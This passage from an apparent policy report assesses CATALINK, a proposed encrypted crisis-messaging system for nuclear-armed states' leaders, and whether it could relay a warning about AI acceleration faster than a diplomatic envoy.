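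### Could CATALINK replace the envoy?

The best-developed plan for a crisis line among several rivals is CATALINK, a project of the Institute for Security and Technology. Its starting point is the hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up in 1963. The Stanley Center (2020) quotes President Kennedy's hope that a direct link would prevent "dangerous delays, misunderstandings, and misreadings". That hotline connected two governments, but nine now have nuclear weapons, and some pairs of them have no hotline.

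The Institute for Security and Technology's *The CATALINK Brief* (2026) describes a system with three parts. A leader writes a text message on a simple device called the Puck. The Broker then chooses a route for it. One possible route is an always-on mesh network that relays messages over several frequencies, so a message can still get through when one link fails. Delivery should take minutes.

Rivals would have to trust the equipment, so the designers publish the code and keep it very short. Grosse (2020), in *Security Through Simplicity*, wanted a system "simple enough to be reviewed and adopted by skeptical international competitors". According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *About CATALINK*, each state would build its own devices with parts from suppliers it trusts. Before two leaders could exchange messages, their governments would have to exchange encryption keys in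 person. Only the chosen recipients could read the messages.

CATALINK would relay an AI acceleration warning very quickly, without being able to read it. Unlike an envoy, it could also deliver the same text to several leaders at once. If Washington copied a third leader on a warning to Xi, that leader could later settle an argument about the wording, like the one over whether the April 2026 ceasefire covered Lebanon.

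CATALINK is not yet a working service. The idea came out of meetings at Stanford in 2019, and n2vi describes the published code as a proof of concept that has exchanged a few messages but is "still a long way" from real use. Switzerland and Germany are supporting the project through 2027, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *CATALINK* page. The institute has not named any nuclear-armed state that has adopted the system, and it says most nuclear-armed states, ideally all, would have to support it.

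The design also leaves out most of the likely intermediaries because it is for leaders of nuclear-armed states. Pakistan could join, but Singapore and Switzerland could not. The design might cover AI warnings, since the institute mentions disaster response as well as nuclear crises.

The institute's Geneva workshop included an exercise with four fictional nuclear powers whose communications were failing. Participants found that intermediaries helped authenticate messages but could cause significant delays. The institute calls these findings preliminary, and it has a product design to promote. Delay matters much less for a warning about AI research than in a nuclear crisis, where leaders may have only minutes.

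CATALINK wouldn't solve the problem that led Washington to turn to Singapore, because a leader who refuses telephone calls can also ignore text messages. The two governments would also have to exchange keys while they were still on speaking terms.
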